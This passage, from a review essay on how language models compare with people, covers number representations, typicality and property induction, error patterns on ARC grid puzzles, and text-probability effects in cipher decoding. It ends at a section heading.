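Other researchers describe number codes as combinations of waves. A feature with a period of 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it has the same value for 3, 13 and 23. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families and found that the same 63 wave frequencies were the strongest in all of them.

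However, such a pattern may not be useful to the model. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in many kinds of model, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text. But a probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer's states with a kappa of 0.85, and did no better than chance on the LSTM's states. The researchers prove that a strong wave is necessary but not sufficient for reading the last digit in this way.

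A model may keep these codes for exact digits and also represent approximate size on a compressed scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between internal states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, logarithmic distance explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for the plain difference. Logarithmic distance also explained much more than digit count did. But every number above 10 except 15 ended in zero, so the experiment could show little about a code for the last digit.

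### Why the spacing might be compressed

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers in web pages and found that the frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^(−0.77). A number is therefore about 6 times as common as one ten times larger.

The high frequency of small numbers could produce a compressed number line, because a system with limited precision does best to use most of it on the values it encounters most often. For frequencies like these, the best spacing is roughly logarithmic. On this common-problem reading, people and models might have similar number lines because both adapted to a world in which small numbers are common.

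Frequency could also create a misleading resemblance. A model has fewer chances to learn the differences between rare numbers, so its internal states for them might be similar for that reason alone. As a control, Cacioli measured the distances between internal states for 26 nouns whose frequencies matched those of the numbers. These distances followed the nouns' meanings and had little to do with their frequency. This makes rarity a less likely explanation for the number results, but a stronger test would be to change the frequencies in the training text, which Cacioli did not do.

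Tokenisation is another possible cause, since some models receive 104 as one token and others as three separate digits. But it does not seem to fully explain either code. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into digits, yet Cacioli found compressed spacing in both models, and Levy and Geva found digit-based codes in both. Tokenisation can still affect what a model learns. When Fu and colleagues trained networks only on addition, the networks reliably developed usable waves when numbers spanned several tokens, but not when every number was a single token.

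Networks that weren't trained on human text can also show the human effects. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts in Humans* (2025) reports distance and ratio effects in image-recognition networks. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes a fairly simple network that reproduces both effects for the digits 1 to 9. As with transitive inference, a distance effect alone is weak evidence that a system compares things the way people do.

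### Whether models use these representations

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its internal state. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, while probes of their internal states identified the larger number at least 93% of the time.

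Cacioli also found that models with similar internal spacing can behave differently. In comparisons such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight", Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the numbers differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. By one estimate, Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell two numbers apart reliably, which is within the human range of 10% to 25%. Mistral had similar internal spacing, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers. Mistral also scored only 50% on one test with ordinary digits, but both models scored over 97% on another, so the wording of the prompt may have caused the low score.

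Cacioli then steered the models along a direction associated with size, to test whether they use it in comparisons. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as steering in random directions did. In the later layer where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, steering along the size direction had little more effect than steering in a random one. The model's most human-like spacing of numbers therefore seems to contribute little to its comparisons. However, Cacioli tested only one direction, derived from 26 numbers, and the later layers may use size in a way this method cannot detect.

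Levy and Geva also found causal evidence for the digit-based code. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and turned the code for one digit halfway round its circle, which should change that digit by 5. For example, changing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. An earlier method that treated numbers as points on a line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The model therefore uses the digit code to some extent when it repeats a number, but the experiment did not test comparisons.

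Štefánik and colleagues changed the wave-based code in models that had made arithmetic mistakes, moving the internal state towards one that their probe would decode as the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. It shows that the code can influence what a model writes, but because the researchers supplied the correct answers, it doesn't show that the model had worked them out.

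The most relevant intervention study is *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, in which El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They found a small set of directions in the models' internal states that encoded the relevant numbers, and changing the states along these directions changed the models' answers. This is good evidence that models use such a representation to compare remembered facts, but it does not show that the representation causes a human-like distance effect. A direct test would be to change the spacing between numbers inside a model and see whether stretching it reduced errors on close pairs and compressing it increased them.

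## Typicality and the inheritance of properties between categories

People also think that some numbers are better examples of their kind than others. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), Lupyan reports that many people consider 798 "less even" than 400, and that they make similar judgements about other categories with strict rules. For example, people often reject triangles whose sides all differ in length, even if they can define a triangle exactly. Barncard (2013), in *Even or odd*, describes another of Lupyan's questions, about a contest open only to grandmothers in which every entrant had an equal chance of winning. People tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

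Typicality is how well an item represents its category. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked 209 people to rate 565 items from ten categories. They rated robins as more typical birds than penguins, and chairs as more typical furniture than vases. People are also quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category.

Typicality also affects what people conclude from new information. These conclusions may show whether a person or model uses a stored system of categories or only compares things by similarity.

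### How people extend a new property

Suppose you learn that robins have sesamoid bones, and you know nothing else about such bones. You might conclude that all birds have them. Lance Rips reported in 1975 that people draw this kind of conclusion more readily from a typical member of a category than from an odd one. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction* (1990), described 13 patterns in such judgements, which psychologists call category-based induction. Four of them are:

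| Pattern | People find this stronger | People find this weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Robins have it, so all birds do | Penguins have it, so all birds do |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters have it, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos have it, so all mammals do |
| Non-monotonicity | Flies have it, so bees do | Flies and orangutans have it, so bees do |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins have it, so all birds do | Robins have it, so ostriches do |

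The inclusion fallacy is a plain error because if all birds have the property, then ostriches do too, so the conclusion about ostriches must be at least as likely as the conclusion about all birds. The conjunction fallacy breaks the same rule of probability.

Non-monotonicity is odder, because adding evidence weakens the conclusion, but it isn't clearly an error. If someone picked these facts to help you guess about bees, the mention of orangutans suggests that the property isn't specific to insects. But if the facts came up at random, a property that flies and orangutans share is probably widespread, which should make you more confident about bees.

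Osherson and colleagues explained all these patterns with a formula that combines two quantities:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity is how much the animal in the conclusion resembles the closest animal in the evidence. Coverage is how well the evidence represents the smallest category that includes every animal mentioned. It equals the average similarity between each member of that category and the animal in the evidence closest to that member. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

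Suppose that α is 0.5, the similarity of flies to bees is 0.8, and the coverage of insects by flies is 0.6. The argument from flies to bees then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. Adding orangutans leaves the similarity at 0.8, since flies are still the closest match to bees. But the smallest category that includes all three is now animals, many of which resemble neither flies nor orangutans. If coverage falls to 0.3, the strength falls to 0.55.

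### Stored categories or similarity

Property inheritance runs from a category to its members. Given that birds have a certain hormone, a system that passes properties down a stored taxonomy, or tree of categories, should attribute the hormone equally to all birds. A system that compares things by similarity should be more confident that robins have it than that penguins do.

People are more confident that a property of birds applies to robins than to penguins, even when they agree that penguins are birds. Steven Sloman found this in experiments from 1998, which Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) describe in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. Sloman concluded that people might be judging similarity instead of consulting a stored taxonomy.

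The premise "all birds have the hormone" implies that penguins have it, but "birds have the hormone" allows exceptions, just as "birds fly" does. Linguists call the second kind of statement a generic. In a 2002 experiment by Gelman and colleagues, children as young as four and adults extended a new property to a particular bear most readily after hearing about "all bears", less readily after "bears", and least readily after "some bears".

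Some recent models follow the same order. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, first checked whether ten models that handle both images and text could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some", as the original experimenters had done with children. Two models went on to the main test, and both showed the human order. Their internal states for "every bear" also resembled those for "all bears", so the models were grouping the statements by more than their wording. If a model distinguishes generics from statements about "all", it may be quite reasonable for it to be uncertain whether a generic about birds applies to penguins.

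### Early tests of language models

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested models such as BERT and GPT-2 on Rosch's 565 items. For each item, they first measured the probability each model gave to its category, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". These probabilities correlated with Rosch's typicality ratings at between 0.24 and 0.41. An n-gram model using sequences of up to five words from Wikipedia did almost as well as some of the smaller neural models, so common phrases could account for much of this modest correlation.

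Their second test used invented properties. They measured how much a sentence like "Robins can dax" raised the probability of "All birds can dax". A model might just repeat "can dax", so they corrected for the phrase's probability after the wrong category, as in "All fruits can dax". The correlations were again modest, at 0.27 to 0.45. Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone was not enough to learn typicality as people do. But larger models had generally done better on the first test, so the result could have reflected limits of the models rather than the text.

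*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested property inheritance in 22 models using invented animals. A model should assign "can fly" a higher probability after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" than after the same words with "penguin" in place of "robin". The models did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then put both birds in the same text, introducing a wug as a robin and then a dax as a penguin. The models should have assigned "can fly" a higher probability for the wug than for the dax, but average accuracy fell to 47%. When the sentence about the penguin came first, accuracy was 59%, so the models seem to have favoured whichever invented animal the text had mentioned last. The larger models that read from left to right did worst, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored as much as 26 points below chance. This suggests these models relied heavily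 on nearby words. However, nobody gave people the same test, so we can't tell from these results whether the errors were human-like.

### GPT-4 and the human patterns

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested eleven of the patterns Osherson and colleagues had described. They wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-3.5 did poorly and often seemed to respond to the order of the arguments. GPT-4 matched people on typicality and similarity and, like them, favored narrower conclusions. The researchers tried four prompts and reported results from the best one, which may slightly overstate GPT-4's performance.

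GPT-4 did the opposite of people on arguments like the one about flies and bees. It rated the argument stronger when orangutans were added, often with the explanation that more examples make a conclusion more likely. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did not take into account why someone would choose those facts. It may equally have treated them as a random sample, in which case its answer makes sense.

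In the diversity tests, GPT-4 favored varied evidence for conclusions about all mammals and all birds. Osherson and colleagues had reported the same preference in people, but the participants in this experiment did not show it. GPT-4 may have been closer to the published finding because its training data described the research, though the value of varied evidence is also a sound principle that it could have learned from other text. GPT-4 did not reproduce every published error. For birds, it reliably avoided the inclusion fallacy, while the participants showed no clear preference.

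In a second experiment, 610 people rated arguments one at a time. When the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage formula's predictions did. But when the evidence was a single animal and the conclusion was about all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. GPT-3.5 did better on these broad conclusions. Han and colleagues suspect that post-training had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts.

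### Taxonomy and similarity in the same model

None of these experiments could show whether a model used a taxonomy or similarity, because members of a category usually resemble one another. Rodriguez and colleagues separated the two by including items that resemble a category's members but don't belong to it. For example, a bee is more similar to the average bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82) on a measure derived from human similarity judgements, while a cabinet is much less similar (0.08).

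Researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that penguins are daxable?" The questions covered 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and another 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. The models' answers matched category membership 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers had chosen the non-members. The models also answered "no" at least 83% of the time when the question named a different property from the premise, so they weren't just saying "yes" to any related pair.

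The models also gave "yes" a higher probability when an item resembled the category more, whether or not it was a member. On average, though, the probability of "yes" stayed above one half for members and seldom exceeded it for non-members, so membership largely determined the answer and similarity affected how certain it was.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used a form of activation patching to look for the part of the internal state that encodes whether one category is a kind of another. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a property of birds extends to orchids, and part of its internal state is then replaced with the same part from a run about birds and robins. If that part encodes that the second category is a kind of the first, the answer should change to "yes". A program searched for the part that best passed this test and found it in the middle layers, at the last token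 of the second category.

They repeated the test on pairs where membership and similarity conflict, such as birds with penguins and birds with bees. The table shows how often the swap had the predicted effect:

| Model | All kinds of pair | Pairs where membership and similarity conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 67% |

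If this part carried only category membership, the conflict should have made no difference. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models, much as validity and plausibility are in the models that showed belief bias. The drop is only partly new evidence, because the models' ordinary answers also follow similarity on some of these pairs, and the test counts those answers as failures. When the researchers measured similarity from how words are used in text, the drop was only 3 to 5 points, so the amount of entanglement depends on how one defines similarity.

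The human data in this comparison are incomplete because Sloman did not ask about non-members such as bats. People may also use membership to decide whether to extend a property and similarity to decide how confident to be, but we can't determine this from his experiments.

### Newer models exaggerate typicality

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, found that models were better at picking the more typical of two items when the two differed more in typicality. Models released since then strongly favour a few standard examples. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. When people list trees, 31% name oak first.

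Across 20 categories, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their responses on average, compared with 36% of people's first responses. Part of this gap could arise because a model that assigns "oak" a slightly higher probability than other trees may output it every time. The models' top answer matched people's in only five of the 14 categories with full human data. Some of this disagreement may arise because the human data come from American students around 2004, but the models do not simply have a stronger form of human typicality.

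Post-training seems to cause much of the concentration. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, training on example answers raised the share of answers that matched the other models' favourite from 23% to 54%. But the base model already ranked that favourite above the other leading candidates in 68% of categories, and the training did not change this figure. Itzhak and colleagues found something similar for judgement biases. Pretraining often set the direction of a bias that became visible only after instruction training.

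### Could models learn typicality from text alone?

Under the imitation reading, models can produce these patterns without a similarity mechanism like ours. People write about robins more often than about many other birds, and they describe robins in more standard ways. A model that learned these habits would also make graded judgements.

Parikh's results do not fit the simplest version of this idea, that models favour common words. The models' top answer had the highest word frequency of all their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables, while "carrot" made up 92%. However, these word frequencies cover every use of a word. It would be more relevant to know how often people write "carrot" when giving an example of a vegetable.

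Invented words rule out some kinds of copying. A model can't have memorised whether penguins are daxable, but it may still have learned from text to associate "robin" with "bird". Calling the animal a wug doesn't fully solve this, because the prompt still identifies a wug as a robin. A stronger test would invent both the animals and their properties, and control everything the model reads about them.

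Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, did this with eight invented entities, arranged in a tree so that entities on nearby branches shared more properties, just as a dog shares more with a cat than with a rose. They further trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", but never stated the tree itself.

One property appeared with only one entity, bisder. The researchers measured whether the models extended it to bisder's closest relative, ruper, more than they extended properties of entities from other branches:

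advantage = log P(bisder's property | ruper) − average log P(distant entities' properties | ruper)

The advantage was positive, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. The models also organised the entities internally. When the researchers grouped OLMo 2 1B's states for the eight names by similarity, they recovered the whole tree.

Nobody has ever written a judgement about bisders and rupers, so the models can't have copied these inferences. The result fits the common-problem reading better. Things that share many properties usually share others, and a network can learn this by predicting text about them, without any example of a person reasoning that way. But the models had been trained on a great deal of human writing, and those trained on more of it before the invented entities were introduced generally showed a larger advantage. They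 could have learned from people a general habit of extending properties to similar things.

The experiment also does not test typicality in Rosch's sense. The tree was balanced, so it had no atypical member that lacks many of the properties its relatives share, as a penguin does among birds. The experiment shows that models extend properties further within a category than across categories, which both taxonomy and similarity accounts predict.

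Larger models showed a smaller advantage when the amount of training text stayed the same, and they memorised the individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a small model can't store every fact separately in time, so it represents what related entities have in common, which a large model has less need to do.

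## Wrong answers to abstract grid puzzles

People and models also have to generalise from examples in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, building the answer cell by cell.

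In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. In the first two examples the least common shape is also the rightmost, but in the third it isn't. In the most common wrong answer, the rightmost shape is red, so the people who gave it seem to have found a rule that fits only two of the three examples.

A multiple-choice test would reveal this mistake only if its designer had included it among the options. Without options, errors are also less likely to match by chance, since even a 3 × 3 grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways. *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic* (2023) likewise notes that mistakes on ARC help show which strategy a solver used, because solvers produce their answers from scratch.

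The first comparisons found little resemblance between human and machine errors. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) noted that people often understood the idea but made mistakes in applying it, while the errors of GPT-4 and of specialised programs were harder to categorise. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected 15,744 attempts from 1,729 people and compared their wrong answers with those of two systems, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People and both systems got about 19% of cells wrong in these answers, but the systems' wrong answers differed from people's in about 25% of cells. The researchers concluded that the errors were "of a different nature". The 25% is hard to interpret, though, because they did not report how much two people's wrong answers differ from each other.

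### Turning a wrong answer into a program

Counting cells cannot show which rule a solver applied. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues looked instead for a program that gives the same wrong answer. Their method, behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis, has four steps:

1. Start with a reference program that solves the puzzle. The programs use a small language of 160 operations, such as rotating a grid or finding its most common colour. A human programmer's solutions were available for 400 puzzles, and a Gemini model wrote them for 361 more.
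2. Show a language model the puzzle, the reference program and one wrong answer. Ask it to change at most two, four or eight lines so that the program gives that answer, with five tries at each limit.
3. Make the changes, delete any lines that no longer affect the result, and run the program on the test grid.
4. Keep the program if its output matches the wrong answer.

In the puzzle about the red shape, replacing "least common" with "rightmost" is enough to reproduce the most common wrong answer. The language model only suggests programs, and running them shows whether they reproduce an answer. In grids of ten or more cells, the researchers still counted a match if up to two cells differed, since people sometimes misclick.

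Before applying the method to the human attempts from 2024, they removed the 18% of wrong attempts that were blank, copied a grid from the puzzle, or came within two cells of the right answer. The method reproduced 49% of the 7,402 remaining attempts for which they had a reference program, or 43% if every cell had to match. They also tried all 16.7 million possible one-line changes to the programs for the 400 training puzzles. This reproduced 26% of the wrong attempts on those puzzles, about half as many as the language model's suggestions did.

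The errors that the method missed may need more changes, or may not follow any coherent rule. The method also cannot add lines, so it probably misses rules that are more complicated than the right one.

A model can also give a wrong answer by misapplying the right rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models similar but simpler puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were images, OpenAI's o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but gave the right grid for only 29.2%.

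### The errors people and models share

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues applied the same method to errors from two open reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with GPT-OSS run at three levels of reasoning effort. The models answered the 400 training puzzles ten times in each setting. The best systems would have made few errors to study. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in a 2026 contest scored 91.25% even on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to these puzzles.

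Both people and models tended to apply rules simpler than the right one. In one puzzle, the solver has to try all eight rotations and reflections of a framed area and choose the one that fits the cells scattered around it. Two of the most common wrong answers each use a single rotation or reflection every time, which makes fourteen lines of the reference program unnecessary.

The method itself favours short programs because it can replace or delete lines but not add them. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on right answers. On the training puzzles, programs for people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the reference programs, compared with 5.2% for right answers. This control may not remove the whole bias, because leaving out almost any step makes the answer wrong, so a program that gives the right answer has to keep most of its steps. Wrong answers made by changing the reference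 programs at random would be a fairer comparison.

About 21% of the human errors that the method reproduced came from rules that fit only some of the examples. Another 2% came from rules that fit every example but gave a different answer from the intended one, so they are arguably as valid as the intended rule.

The most common error was picking the wrong feature, such as the rightmost shape instead of the least common one. It made up 45% of the reproduced human errors on the training puzzles. Leaving out a step accounted for 12%, and using the wrong transformation for 11%. For example, in a puzzle whose solution is four copies of a grid, each turned 90 degrees further than the last, some people copied the grid without turning it and others mirrored it. On the 56 puzzles where people and every model setting made at least one reproduced error, picking the wrong feature accounted for 64% of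 Qwen's errors and 62% of those from GPT-OSS at high effort.

These categories are approximate. Another Gemini model sorted the programs into types, and in a test on 148 artificial errors of known type, the whole procedure identified the right type at most 76% of the time. Even when given the programs that had produced the artificial errors, the model was right only 85% of the time. The whole procedure was less accurate mainly because different programs can produce the same grid.

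### What changes with reasoning effort

The table covers all the reproduced errors on the training puzzles. "Extra shortening" is how much shorter the error programs were than the programs for right answers, in percentage points of the reference program's length.

| | Right answers | Extra shortening | Rule fits some examples | Error fits no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 13.9 | 22% | 22% |
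| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 14.7 | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 15.3 | 33% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 21.1 | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 24.5 | 15% | 33% |

At lower effort settings, GPT-OSS applied simpler rules, and fewer of them fitted any of the examples. On the 56 shared puzzles, the share of errors from picking the wrong feature fell from 62% at high effort to 49% at medium and 43% at low. The change in how much the model shortened rules across settings is better evidence than the amount at any one setting, because the method's preference for short programs should affect all three similarly.

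People most resemble GPT-OSS at medium effort, except in the length of the programs. That setting is also the closest to people in accuracy. Picking the wrong feature made up 45.2% of people's errors and 45.7% of the model's errors at that setting. The mix of error types may therefore depend more on how hard the puzzles are for the solver than on whether the solver is a person or a model.

### Where people and models differ

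People and models mostly struggled with different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with a model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Only about 12 people attempted each puzzle, so the human success rates are rough estimates and the true correlation is probably somewhat higher, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

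The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors based on which operations in the program had changed. Given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in 10% to 16% of model errors and about 5% of human errors. People more often skipped a single drawing or recolouring step.

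GPT-OSS at medium effort had nearly the same mix of error types as people, but classifiers were better at telling its errors from human ones (68% to 69%) than they were for the two settings with higher accuracy (57% to 63%). This may be because the classifiers had about three times as many medium-effort errors to learn from.

Two errors of the same type can also involve different features. People saw coloured pictures, while the models received rows of digits that stood for colours. In one puzzle used by Beger and colleagues, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer. A person looking at the colours would have no digits to sort. Yet this error and the one about the rightmost shape would presumably both count as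 picking the wrong feature.

Similar differences appear even when the answers are right. With puzzles in text form, about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. People's rules usually mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. Nobody has tested whether people would use such rules if they also had to work from digits.

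### Settling for a rule that is good enough

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues suggest that both people and models are satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A solver might find a simple rule that works for two examples and stop looking. If so, less reasoning effort would lead to less searching and simpler rules, which fits the results for GPT-OSS.

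A solver who checks the examples in order and stops early should often end up with a rule that fits only the first ones. Among people's partly fitting rules on the training puzzles, 41% fitted the first example or first few, and 17% the last. On the 56 shared puzzles, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a similar pattern, with 36% fitting the first and 22% the last. But when the researchers counted errors on all the training puzzles, GPT-OSS showed this pattern at every level of effort, and only Qwen did not. People and models may therefore differ less in this respect than the shared puzzles suggest.

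A simpler explanation for the order effect is that puzzle designers may put the simplest example first. A rule that misses a later complication would then fit the early examples, however the solver arrived at it. Presenting the examples in random order would test this.

A bigger problem for the satisficing account is that 77% of the reproduced human errors came from rules that fit none of the examples. People would probably find such a rule good enough only if they accepted near misses. Some may well do so, since copying a grid four times without turning it still gets one quarter of the answer right.

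The programs also describe the rule a solver applied but not how the solver found it. Someone who coloured the rightmost shape red may have stopped at the first idea, or may have tried five others and given up. Response times can help distinguish the two. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared attempts by people and six reasoning models at the same ARC puzzles. People took about a quarter longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, as one would expect if they sometimes stopped too soon. The models' chains of thought were about a quarter longer when they failed.

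A model could still end up with a poor rule after a long search, but stopping early doesn't seem to be its main problem. Wang had only one answer from each model to each puzzle, so the comparison is partly between different models rather than between good and bad attempts by the same model.

### Similar types of error on different puzzles

On abstract grid puzzles, people and models make the same types of error but match only weakly in which puzzles they fail. This weakens the case for a shared mechanism, because solvers who search for rules in the same way should usually find the same puzzles hard. People and models might still search in the same way but start from different ideas, perhaps because people see shapes and models receive digits. The shared mechanism would then be little more than trying simple rules first.

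This fits the common-problem reading at least as well. Many rules fit three examples, so a solver with limited time should try simple ones first, and will sometimes accept one that is too simple. The imitation reading is less plausible. The human answers have been public since 2024, but a model that learned its errors from them should fail the same puzzles as people.

The method could also have created some of the similarity. Gemini models proposed and sorted the programs for both people and models, so if they tended to replace a calculated colour with a fixed one, for example, the two sets of errors would look more alike. Picking the wrong feature may also be common because the reference programs contain so many choices of colour, position and size, any of which a small change can get wrong. Sorting the study's millions of one-line changes into the same categories would test this. If close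 to half of those changes also picked the wrong feature, the figure of 45% would be very weak evidence about how people reason.

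## Errors that follow the probability of the text

Most of the experiments so far start from an error that people make and check whether models make it too. This approach can't reveal errors that only models make. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues warn that it can also make models look more human than they are, because a test designed for people tends to bring out the mistakes that people make.

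Some researchers predict a system's errors from the problem that shaped it, then test for them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a case of computational-level analysis, a method from cognitive science. Biologists explain human back pain similarly. Our spines evolved for walking on four legs, so they cope less well with walking upright.

Language models spend most of their training learning to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when the task is common in text. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed rule, where neither should matter.

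### Decoding two messages by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. In the version called rot-13, the shift is 13 places, so decoding means moving each letter back 13. These two coded messages differ by one letter:

| Coded message | Second word, letter by letter | Decoded message |
|---|---|---|
| Fgnl urer | U → H, R → E, E → R, R → E | Stay here |
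| Fgnl uner | U → H, N → A, E → R, R → E | Stay hare |

Someone who follows the rule should find them equally easy. But "Stay here" is a common phrase, and hardly anyone writes "Stay hare".

Bayes' rule shows why this could matter to a model:

P(answer given code) is proportional to P(code given answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and P(answer) is how likely the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so P(answer) makes no difference. Suppose a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, so that for "Fgnl uner" the fit of "Stay hare" is only 20 times as good as that of "Stay here". As text, "Stay here" is 1,000 times as likely as "Stay hare". The odds are then 1,000 / 20 = 50 to 1 in favour of "Stay here", which is wrong. For "Fgnl urer", with the same ratios, the odds are 20 × 1,000 = 20,000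 to 1 in favour of "Stay here", which is right.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested this on five models, including the 2023 version of GPT-4. Their likely messages were sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made the unlikely messages by replacing some words with less expected ones and shuffling the result, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the unlikely ones.

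The direction of the errors is better evidence than the gap in accuracy, because shuffled sentences might be harder for some other reason. In another test, the researchers changed one word of a likely sentence so that it said people's names were "chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead. On such messages, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the likely sentence more often than the right one.

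The effect also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of 10, which appear in text more often than their neighbours. The difficulty of counting does not easily explain this, because a list of 30 words takes longer to count than a list of 29. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found that models were also better at the much simpler task of continuing a repeating pattern when the pattern consisted of common tokens.

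Accuracy also depended heavily on how common the task was. People use rot-13 online to hide puzzle hints and spoilers, and it appears in web text over 100 times as often as rot-12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 got at least 50% right on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% on every other shift. Its wrong answers on rare shifts were often famous quotations. For example, it decoded a rot-10 message about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

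Rot-13 has another advantage, though, which is that a model that shifts letters in the wrong direction still gets the right answer, because moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 places back. Shifts of 1 and 3 are easier too, because they involve fewer steps. But the pattern also appeared in tasks without these complications. GPT-4 did much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a word game that alters English words, and 23% into a rare version.

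In most tasks, the probability of the input mattered much less than that of the output. McCoy and colleagues had also predicted this, reasoning that neural networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

These results are historical. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and mostly answered without a chain of thought.

### When the written steps are right and the answer is wrong

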